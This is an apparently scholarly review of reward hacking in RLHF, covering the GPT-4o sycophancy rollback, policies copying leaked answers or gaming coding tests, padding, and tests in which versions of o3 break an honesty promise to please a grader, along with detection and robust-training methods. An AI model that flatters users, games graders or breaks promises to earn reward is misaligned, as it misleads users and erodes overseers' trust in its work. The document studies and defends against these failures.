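In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

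Before its release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had therefore collected new human judgments of the new policy's own answers, which should have exposed the padding in the example above. But the trial and the new reward signal both measured users' approval, so if flattery earned more thumbs-up ratings in training, it would probably also make the model more popular in a trial. The trial and the training signal shared a flaw, much as SNLI's test and training sets shared artifacts. The expert testers, who spent much longer with the model and judged it against OpenAI's guidelines,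 came closer to noticing the problem.

This case is less controlled than the others because OpenAI changed several things at once and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The case still shows that new labels help only if they measure what developers want.

### Loopholes in the training tasks

A policy can also earn reward without doing anything unusual if every training task contains a loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted such loopholes in mathematics and coding problems. In one version of the mathematics task, they put the correct answer at the start of each problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. Policies trained on these problems learned to copy the number while still writing plausible reasoning.

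The researchers compared one of these policies with another trained on problems without the leaked answers. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly during both training runs, so neither measure revealed the copying. They exposed it by replacing the ID with a wrong answer, which the policy often followed. Pfungst had separated the cue from the correct answer in the same way when he tested Clever Hans with cards that the questioner had not seen.

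In another version, the program that checked the answers accepted any negative number. The policy reasoned as usual and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer. Counting negative answers would easily reveal this, but somebody would have to think of doing it.

To detect copying without knowing the loophole, the researchers cut the policy's reasoning short at various points and forced it to answer. A policy that is copying can earn the reward after very little reasoning. In one test on mathematics problems, this method, called TRACE, reached an F1 score close to 1, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A 72-billion-parameter language model that read the full reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. TRACE works only if exploiting the loophole is easier than solving the problem, and it is hard to see how it would apply to padding, where there is no final answer for the policy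 to reach early.

Some loopholes occur without anyone planting them. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a policy on 1,000 multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A policy can earn the reward on such questions by guessing, even if its reasoning is wrong. The policy's accuracy climbed on the training questions but stalled on separate test questions. In this case, held-out questions did reveal a problem, presumably because the patterns the policy exploited in training did not carry over to the test.

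Their detection method, GRIFT, calculates how the policy's parameters would have to change to make a given response's reasoning more likely, and sorts responses into two groups by the direction of that change. Someone then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the exploits. On the LSAT questions, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a language model reading the reasoning, though the labels treated as correct were GPT-5's judgments. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of the responses were exploits, because the sorting method tends to produce groups of similar size.

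### Finding exploits as outliers

The padding example makes outlier tests look useless, but they have worked well in experiments that measure something more informative than length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that first compresses each response and then scores the compressed version. Training aims to keep the information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest:

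maximize I(*S*; *Y*) − β I(*X*; *S* | *Y*)

Here *X* is the pair of responses, *S* is its compressed version, and *Y* is the preference label. I(*S*; *Y*) is the mutual information between *S* and *Y*, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The last term is the information *S* retains about the responses beyond what the label accounts for, and β sets how strongly training discourages it.

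The researchers tested this in simulations like Gao and colleagues', using a larger reward model in place of human judgment. The policy's score from the larger model eventually fell when training used an ordinary reward model but kept rising when it used InfoRM.

They also noticed that over-optimized policies produced many outliers among the compressed responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers confirmed this with four language models and 15 datasets. They measured how unusual a response was by its Mahalanobis distance:

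*D* = √((*s* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − μ))

Here *s* is the compressed response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's compressed responses. With a single feature, such as length, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. With many features, *D* also accounts for how they vary together, so a response can be an outlier because it combines ordinary features in an unusual way.

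Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were much further from the mean than the same policy's other responses. Responses without signs of hacking stayed close to the starting policy's. With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also began to rate that policy's answers as worse later in training. In these experiments, the distance separated exploitation from ordinary changes in the policy, which the test on average length could not do.

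The researchers also subtracted the distance from the reward during training to discourage outliers, using Llama 2 7B as the policy. They compared this policy with one trained using an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On prompts asking for help, GPT-4 preferred the first policy's responses in 66% of comparisons and the second's in 10%, and the rest were ties.

Two limits make it uncertain how far this success extends. GPT-4 looked for known signs of hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so the experiments show only that the distance detects exploits with those signs. Any other exploit would have counted as normal. The method also depends on the compression, since outliers among an ordinary reward model's internal representations did not reliably match the hacked responses.

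In the padding example, InfoRM would probably keep length, because its training objective favours any feature that predicts the labels, whatever the reason, and length is an excellent predictor. Compression might instead discard length, in which case padding would earn nothing. Miao and colleagues did find that policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model. If InfoRM kept only length, the share of answers beyond its usual outlier threshold would rise from 1% to about 6%. A policy whose longer answers really were better would produce the same rise if its lengths had the same distribution.

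### When every reward model agrees

Another way to look for errors in reward models is to train several and see where they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had almost the same held-out accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretrained models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT similarly scored almost equally on MultiNLI but very differently on HANS.

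Averaging the scores of different reward models can help, because a response that exploits one model's mistake may not score well on the others. When the researchers picked the best of 64 summaries using the average score of five reward models, each built from a different pretrained model, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. These win rates are probably too high, because they were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. In policies trained with reinforcement learning, that model detected less reward hacking than did a separate language model that had not seen the preference data.

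Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that all five reward models had missed, and found several:

- **Helpfulness:** about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. After training, about half of the policy's responses were.
- **Reddit summaries:** summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
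- **Factual summaries of news articles:** summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

The reward models for the news summaries were NLI classifiers, trained on ANLI, that scored a summary by whether the article entailed it. SNLI's workers had found that they could easily write a sentence that a caption entailed by leaving out details, and the policy apparently learned to do the same. The classifiers were not necessarily wrong, because a vague summary can be true, but they measured only part of what makes a summary good.

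The lists are harder to explain. They were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so no simple artifact linked them to the label. Five reward models still learned to score them highly, and averaging the models' scores gave no protection.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement cannot reveal such mistakes. They treat each reward model's score as the true quality plus an error. If *J* reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their average score has variance

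σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68σ², and adding more models can never bring it below 0.6σ². In one experiment with real reward models, four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Disagreement reflects only the part of the errors that differs between models, so five reward models that all score length would agree perfectly about the padded answers.

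Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify a shared error. Suppose five reward models all raise their scores by 0.8 when an answer gets longer. The extra text may have improved the answer by 0.8, or it may be padding that every model overrates by 0.8, and the scores would be the same in both cases. Only outside evidence, such as a reliable human judgment or a program that checks the answer, can distinguish them.

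Averaging reward models is still worthwhile. In a test on 120 mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used reward models to choose among 32 answers to each problem. The average of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single one typically did, and overstated the chosen answer's quality less.

### Could both findings be right?

The finding that InfoRM detects exploits during training is compatible with the finding that ensembles miss them, because the two methods measure different things. An ensemble measures disagreement between reward models, while InfoRM measures distance from the starting policy's responses. Several reward models can make the same mistake about a response that is unlike anything in their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this was happening, and recommended methods that account for distance from the preference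 data. InfoRM roughly does this, although it measures distance from the starting policy's responses instead, so it might have caught some of the exploits that the ensemble missed.

A check for unfamiliar responses might not have caught the lists. If the starting policy wrote lists about as often as they appeared in the preference data, each list would have been a familiar kind of response, and only the frequency of lists would have been unusual. The researchers noticed the increase by counting lists, but they could not tell from the count whether the extra lists were helpful.

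An experiment could measure how many exploits of this kind remain. Researchers would train a policy against an InfoRM reward model and set aside the responses that the distance test flags. People would then compare the remaining responses with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts, without a list of known exploits to guide them. If the remaining responses were as much better as the reward model predicted, the distance test would be enough to find most of the exploitation. If the reward had risen but the answers were no better, the policy would be exploiting the reward model with answers that look normal, as the padding policy does. The GPT-4o update suggests that the people comparing the answers should have time to check them, rather than just say which one they like.

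## Do contrast sets and adversarial search work for reward models?

If the better response were also the longer one in every training pair, a reward model could not learn from those pairs whether people were choosing for quality or for length. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove this in *RRM* for any artifact perfectly correlated with quality. Suppose people choose by quality alone, and the gap in quality between two responses, *d*, always equals the gap in length. People then prefer the first response with probability σ(*d*). A reward model that scores quality predicts σ(*d*) for every pair, and so does one that scores length or any weighted average of the two. All these models have the same training loss and held-out accuracy.

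Only pairs in which the better response is shorter could distinguish these reward models. Real preference data contain some, just as MultiNLI contained a few exceptions to the word overlap rule. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, the longer response was preferred about 60% of the time. But a reward model may need more exceptions than its data contain. NLI researchers created more by editing examples or by asking people to fool a model, and several groups have now tried both approaches on reward models. Their methods differ in whether they can detect artifacts that nobody has identified yet, and only some of the groups checked whether the policies also improved.

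### Pairing prompts with the wrong responses

Liu and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph. The prompt and the two responses determine a quality signal, which is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The two responses alone determine an artifact signal, which reflects features such as length, bold type and stock phrases. Either signal may influence the label, and the aim is a reward model whose output does not depend on the artifact signal.

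Their remedy is to pair prompts with responses written for other prompts. For each original pair, they draw two more pairs at random. This gives six responses, of which two answer the prompt and four do not. From these they make 14 new pairs:

- Eight compare a response written for the prompt with one written for another prompt, and the response written for the prompt always wins.
- Six compare two responses written for other prompts, and the label is a tie.

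Suppose the prompt asks how to boil an egg, one borrowed response is a long history of France with bold headings, and another is a one-line joke. Neither helps with the egg, so they tie, and a reward model that gives points for length or bold type is penalized. This works even if nobody knows beforehand that bold type is a problem. Workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study had done much the same by hand when they kept an NLI hypothesis and rewrote its premise.

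The new reward model scored 84.15% on RewardBench, compared with 80.61% for an ordinary one. It did better on difficult chat questions (65.6% against 51.5%) and on safety, but worse on reasoning (90.6% against 94.6%).

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour preferred responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. For each prompt, a language model wrote five responses, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge picks the policy's answers over GPT-4's. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

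| Reward model behind the policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points but the uncorrected rate rose by only two, so much of the improvement consists of writing shorter answers that the judge rates about as highly. ODIN, an older method that removes only the effect of length from the reward, achieved more than three quarters of the length-controlled gain. However, RRM did better than ODIN on both win rates, without requiring anyone to identify length as the problem.

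In another test, Liu and colleagues planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training responses. They then added the phrase at random to new answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64 answers. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

### What the swapped prompts leave in place

RRM defines an artifact as a feature that depends only on the responses. Agreement with the user's opinion falls outside this definition because it also depends on what the user said. If annotators preferred agreeable answers, those labels stay in the data, and the swapped pairs do not contradict them, because an agreeable answer to the user's question should beat an answer to a different question anyway.

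Even a length bias could survive if the reward model learned to put relevance first and to reward length only among relevant answers. This rule fits all the swapped pairs, as well as the 60% of original pairs in which people preferred the longer response. The training data therefore permit it, although the shorter answers from RRM's policy suggest that the reward model did not fully adopt it.

The swapped pairs mostly teach relevance, which is only a small part of why people prefer one response to another. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a response, and used its error to measure relevance. The preferred response scored as more relevant than a rewrite with added stylistic quirks in up to 87.7% of cases, but it scored as more relevant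 than the rejected response only about half the time, no better than guessing. Adding the measure to reward model training still raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, although Lu and colleagues had to limit its use because a proper refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic.

### Same responses, different prompt

A contrast set for reward models can keep the responses fixed and change the prompt so that a different response should win. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 of these sets, each with four responses that differ in style, for example in how formal, concise or technical they are. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. In a set about armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases,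 to check whether the reward model ranks the responses the same way when the wording changes.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order, so its top-ranked response would be right for one prompt in four. Its pairwise accuracy would be exactly 50%, because the correct order of any two responses reverses between their two prompts, and a fixed ranking would match only one of them.

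| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, Skywork had the best pairwise accuracy and Qwen3-235B had the best score for picking the right response out of four. Both clearly use the prompt, but they pick the wrong response about half the time. Some of these errors may come from flaws in the benchmark, since language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the sets.

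RMGAP penalizes any fixed preference among styles, even one nobody has thought of, provided the four responses differ in that respect. It does not test whether a reward model overrates padded or confidently wrong responses, because Zhou and Li tried to make all four responses good. They also trained no policies, and they cite earlier evidence that a better benchmark score may not lead to a better policy.

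### Same meaning, different words

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse of a contrast set by changing the text while keeping the right answer the same. It applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, and tests ten of RewardBench's top reward models. All types of reward model lost accuracy, sometimes falling below 50%. Of the seven built to output a score, the one with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

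One transformation exposed an artifact in RewardBench. In every mathematics item, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Liu and colleagues suggest that RRM scored lower on reasoning because artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding, but it may also have lost some points because it relied less on the format.

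Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response *y* with human rating *s* and paraphrase *y*′, the penalty is:

(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′))²

The weight α sets how strongly training discourages a difference between the two scores.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary model, original items | Paraphrase-trained, original items | Ordinary model, transformed items | Paraphrase-trained, transformed items |
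|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The new model did worse on all the original items but better on the transformed ones, except in safety. As with the reward models for images, developers who relied on the original items would have rejected the more robust model. Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and in some experiments trained a policy on the picks. A language model judge preferred the results from the new reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

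Each of the benchmark's 28 transformations tests for a suspected artifact. The training used only paraphrases but also helped with most of the other transformations, so it reduced the effect of some artifacts that the model hadn't been trained to ignore. It is less likely to help with padding or flattery, because paraphrasing an answer doesn't remove them.

### Training on pairs that differ in one respect

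A reward model has to respond to changes in quality and ignore changes in style. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced Crome, a method that creates training pairs for both purposes. They ask a language model what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

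For style, they tried rewriting the worse of two answers until its content matched the better one's, which leaves mostly differences in style, and labelling the pair a tie. But such rewrites are imperfect, and their main version borrows RRM's idea of placing two answers under an unrelated question. The penalty for a tie is:

−½[log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

It is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

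The ties also guard against a problem seen in POVID, where inserting false details introduced a new pattern. A language model that makes an answer worse may leave other traces, such as making it shorter. Crome reuses the same rewritten pairs with unrelated questions and labels them as ties, so the traces alone no longer predict the label.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM on the same preference data. Starting from Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary reward model scored 81.2% on RewardBench, RRM 82.5% and Crome 87.8%. RRM's gain was smaller than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and its reasoning score rose while its safety score fell, the reverse of the earlier result. How such training affects a particular skill may therefore depend heavily on the data. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 transformations in a reconstruction of reWordBench.

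Some of Crome's advantage could be knowledge copied from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the new answers. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote them, Crome led RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench. When each reward model selected one of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection in 45% of comparisons and RRM's in 22%. The 2026 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also reports gains for policies trained with DPO.

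Crome requires a list of the qualities that make an answer good, though not a list of artifacts. If the language model lists thoroughness as improving every answer, Crome will train the reward model to score thorough answers higher, even where people only want a short reply.

Two methods make more specific changes to the text. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to strip surface features from preferred responses and gives less weight to pairs whose scores change a lot. This raised a small reward model's accuracy on the hardest part of the benchmark RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0%. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) trains policies directly on ties made by altering a known artifact, and finds that a few well-chosen ties can reduce reliance on that artifact as much as a larger random set.

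### A model that looks for errors

ANLI's writers searched for a classifier's mistakes by hand. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, give this job to a language model called the Hacker, while a second network, the Auditor, learns to recognize what the Hacker finds. The reward model itself stays fixed. The training loop has four steps:

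1. The Hacker writes responses and learns to earn a high reward without the Auditor flagging them.
2. A filter selects the responses most likely to be exploits.
3. The Auditor learns to tell these from responses that people preferred, using the reward model's internal representations of both.
4. The Hacker looks for exploits that the updated Auditor misses, while a store of earlier exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them.

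The filter is needed because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. It gives each response a suspicion score of (1 − *C*) × *G*. *G* is the response's reward minus that of the response people preferred, divided by the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. *C* measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's response matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the reward model's internal representations. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

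Suppose the rejected response has a reward of 2, the preferred response 3 and the Hacker's response 5, so *G* is 2. If *C* is 0.9, the suspicion score is 0.2, because the Hacker's response looks like more of what people wanted. If *C* is 0.1, the score is 1.8.

Beigi and colleagues then train an ordinary policy, multiplying each reward by *A*^γ, where *A* is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. With γ at 2, a response keeps 81% of its reward if *A* is 0.9, but only 4% if *A* is 0.2. They measured three kinds of exploitation in policies based on Llama 3.1 8B:

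| Training | Gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees | Average length of summaries (tokens) | Games coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's estimate | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

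The policy trained with the Auditor was almost as helpful as the one trained on the ordinary reward model, and it solved slightly more coding problems. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses is the closest equivalent to what Nie and colleagues did with ANLI. It helped, but less than keeping the Auditor in place throughout the policy's training.

The Hacker can generate far more examples than people can write, and its opponent keeps improving. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, human-written adversarial data was more useful when the opponent improved in this way. But ANLI's writers knew which label they intended, and other people checked it. Beigi and colleagues' filter assesses the Hacker's responses by how the reward model represents them. If annotators had preferred padded responses, the representation of a padded response might lie in the preferred direction, and the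 filter might not flag it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such exploits and flaws in the preference data itself.

The search does not require anyone to name an artifact, but the evaluation covered only three well-known kinds of exploit. The best evidence that the Auditor can catch something new comes from training it on one kind of exploit and testing it on another. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, almost as much as one trained on length. But it reduced gaming of coding tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on coding reduced it to 19.6%.

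Exploitation also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests gave in to mistaken users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although its training had not rewarded this.

### Changing what the policy believes about its grader

A policy that earns high rewards may have learned to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The two kinds of policy behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by changing the policy's beliefs so that what it thinks the grader rewards differs from what it thinks people want.

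They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse this. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each uses the marks its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

The documents have to describe both preferences because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not work well because models often recognize this as a test. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

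They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had opposite preferences.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
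|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the first condition, the early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. The large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the late version honest even though its documents presented the leadership as preferring completion.

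Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model's preference for the grader also grew during training when the choice was only about coding style. When the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional EU law, the model's choices changed comparatively little. These results come from coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how a released model would behave.

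This test, which is run on trained policies, shows whether a policy would exploit an error in a reward model once it believed the grader rewarded doing so. It does not find the errors themselves. A policy can also exploit an error without that belief, which Højmark and colleagues do not count as reward-seeking. For example, a policy that padded its answers out of habit could pass this test and keep padding them.

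## Is the precedent a reason for worry or for confidence?

NLP researchers took about three years to document the artifacts in SNLI, and another year or two to build tests that models relying on shortcuts would fail.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2009 | A model that only compares words beats more than half of the teams in the third RTE challenge |
| 2014 | Lai and Hockenmaier find most of SICK's contradictions by looking for three negative words |
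| 2015 | Bowman and colleagues release SNLI |
| 2017 | Two groups pick the right endings in the story cloze task without reading the stories. Williams and colleagues release MultiNLI, which they collected much as SNLI was |
| 2018 | Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues predict many of SNLI's labels without the premise |
| 2019 | McCoy and colleagues release HANS, Nie and colleagues release ANLI, and Kaushik and colleagues release their edited examples |
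| 2020 | Gardner and colleagues release contrast sets for ten datasets |
| 2026 | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis find that current language models can still use MultiNLI's cues |

The response after 2018 can be read as a reason for confidence, but the years before it can be read as a reason for worry. The early warnings concerned other datasets, and SNLI's creators thought that having people write every sentence would avoid SICK's problems.

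### What went right

Researchers needed only public data and simple classifiers to find the flaws. They published their results, and others built tests to measure reliance on the suspected shortcuts. HANS let anyone check whether a new model still relied on word overlap, and by 2026 language models did well even on new NLI items without the usual cues. If reward models follow the same course, we should expect some embarrassing findings, then better tests and better models.

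Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that many researchers became too pessimistic about language models because of such failures. One of his examples is a 2017 study of SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. Its authors used a simple program to alter the examples in ways that fooled the best models but not people. Later models did much better on the two altered test sets (the scores are F1, out of 100):

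| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The error rates on the altered sets had roughly halved in two years, yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also looked at ten analyses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT.

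The same caution applies to reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues mainly studied very small reward models, and Singhal and colleagues' policies date from 2023. Their results show that artifacts can enter a reward model, but not how badly artifacts affect the reward models that leading developers use now. Someone would have to run the same tests on those models to find out.

Bowman wants accurate accounts of what models can do partly because he thinks very capable systems could have catastrophic effects if nobody prepares for them.

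It is also not very reassuring that the NLI artifacts caused no catastrophe, because an NLI classifier's score mostly affected what researchers believed about its ability, whereas a reward model's scores determine how a policy behaves. A record of what happened after developers released policies trained on flawed rewards would be better evidence than anything from SNLI. One such case is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began withdrawing within days, but only after it had reached users.

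### Fresh labels for the current policy

Developers of reward models can keep collecting labels as the language model changes, which SNLI's creators never did. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model can become unreliable at high rewards because it learned from the initial language model's outputs, which mostly had low rewards. New labels on the updated language model's outputs supply the missing high-reward examples.

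In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic describe how they did this:

1. They trained the best policy they could.
2. Crowd workers compared that policy's responses.
3. The researchers mixed these comparisons with their existing data and trained new reward models.
4. They used the new reward models to train new policies, and then repeated the process.

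Crowd workers preferred the resulting policy to an earlier one trained without the repeated collection. That comparison was not quite fair, because the newer policy had about 20% more preference data and better training settings. A further comparison, meant to address these differences, also favoured the policy trained on the mixture that included fresh data. The researchers worried that reinforcement learning would make the policy's responses, and therefore each new batch of preference data, less varied.

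Such projects typically repeated the cycle weekly, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that more frequent updates bring a larger benefit but also require more computing if developers train new models from scratch each time. Its method avoids this by updating the existing reward model and policy as new choices arrive.

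This is probably the best reason to think that reward models will fare better than SNLI did. If annotators see the policy's latest responses every week, they can spot problems without waiting three years for an outsider to look at the data. For example, they could catch the policy that pads its answers if they noticed that the longer answers were no better.

But fresh labels do not necessarily replace the old ones. Meta's developers started Llama 2's preference data with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Any artifact in those comparisons would have stayed too, though the new data might have diluted it.

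### When annotators share the mistake

New labels can correct a reward model only if annotators can tell which response is better. In NLI, annotators could usually tell which label was correct, as their agreement on SNLI's labels showed.

Judging a policy's output can be much harder. Suppose one answer to a technical question is correct but terse, and another is polished but wrong. Suppose also that specialists choose the correct one 90% of the time, while ordinary annotators choose it 40% of the time because the polish impresses them. A majority vote of five independent specialists is then right about 99% of the time. A majority vote of five independent ordinary annotators is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one. Adding annotators corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes the label less accurate when most annotators make the same mistake.

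Collecting labels repeatedly has the same weakness. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early system that gathered labels throughout training, though most came early, and retrained its reward model 19 times. Collecting labels during training was important for summarization but not for simpler style tasks. However, the summarization policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Human labellers rated these summaries highly, and the researchers suspected that the policies were exploiting the labellers' reliance on simple heuristics. The labellers may have had a sensible reason to like copying, since it avoids inventing facts, but retraining on their choices could only make the policy better at pleasing them.

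Simulations of repeated collection can miss this problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a much larger reward model instead of people to provide the preference labels. This is a reasonable way to study whether new labels correct a reward model that has drifted from its target, but it can't show whether human labellers have the wrong target, because the simulated labels are correct by definition.

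The difficulty of judging responses therefore makes the NLI record less reassuring, especially for questions beyond the annotators' expertise. Developers could measure how much it matters by having the usual annotators compare each new policy with the previous one, and having specialists with time to check every claim do the same. If both groups saw similar improvements over several rounds, the corrections would be working, but if only the usual annotators did, the new labels would be passing on their mistakes.

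### Training that looks for the flaw

SNLI's artifacts stayed about the same size for three years because nothing in the benchmark changed in response to them. A policy's training, by contrast, increases whatever goes with a high reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that is visible in the policy's text, the equation is:

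Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* is how much of the trait a response has, *T* is the average of *s* over the policy's responses, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies a response's probability. The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose 20% of a policy's responses contain flattery. A training step makes each of these 1.2 times as likely and every other response 0.95 times as likely. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.04, so the flattering share rises to 24%. If later steps change the odds by the same factor, the share reaches about 72% after ten steps. The equation holds even if flattery does not cause the high reward. For example, flattery could spread because the flattering responses also happened to be more accurate.

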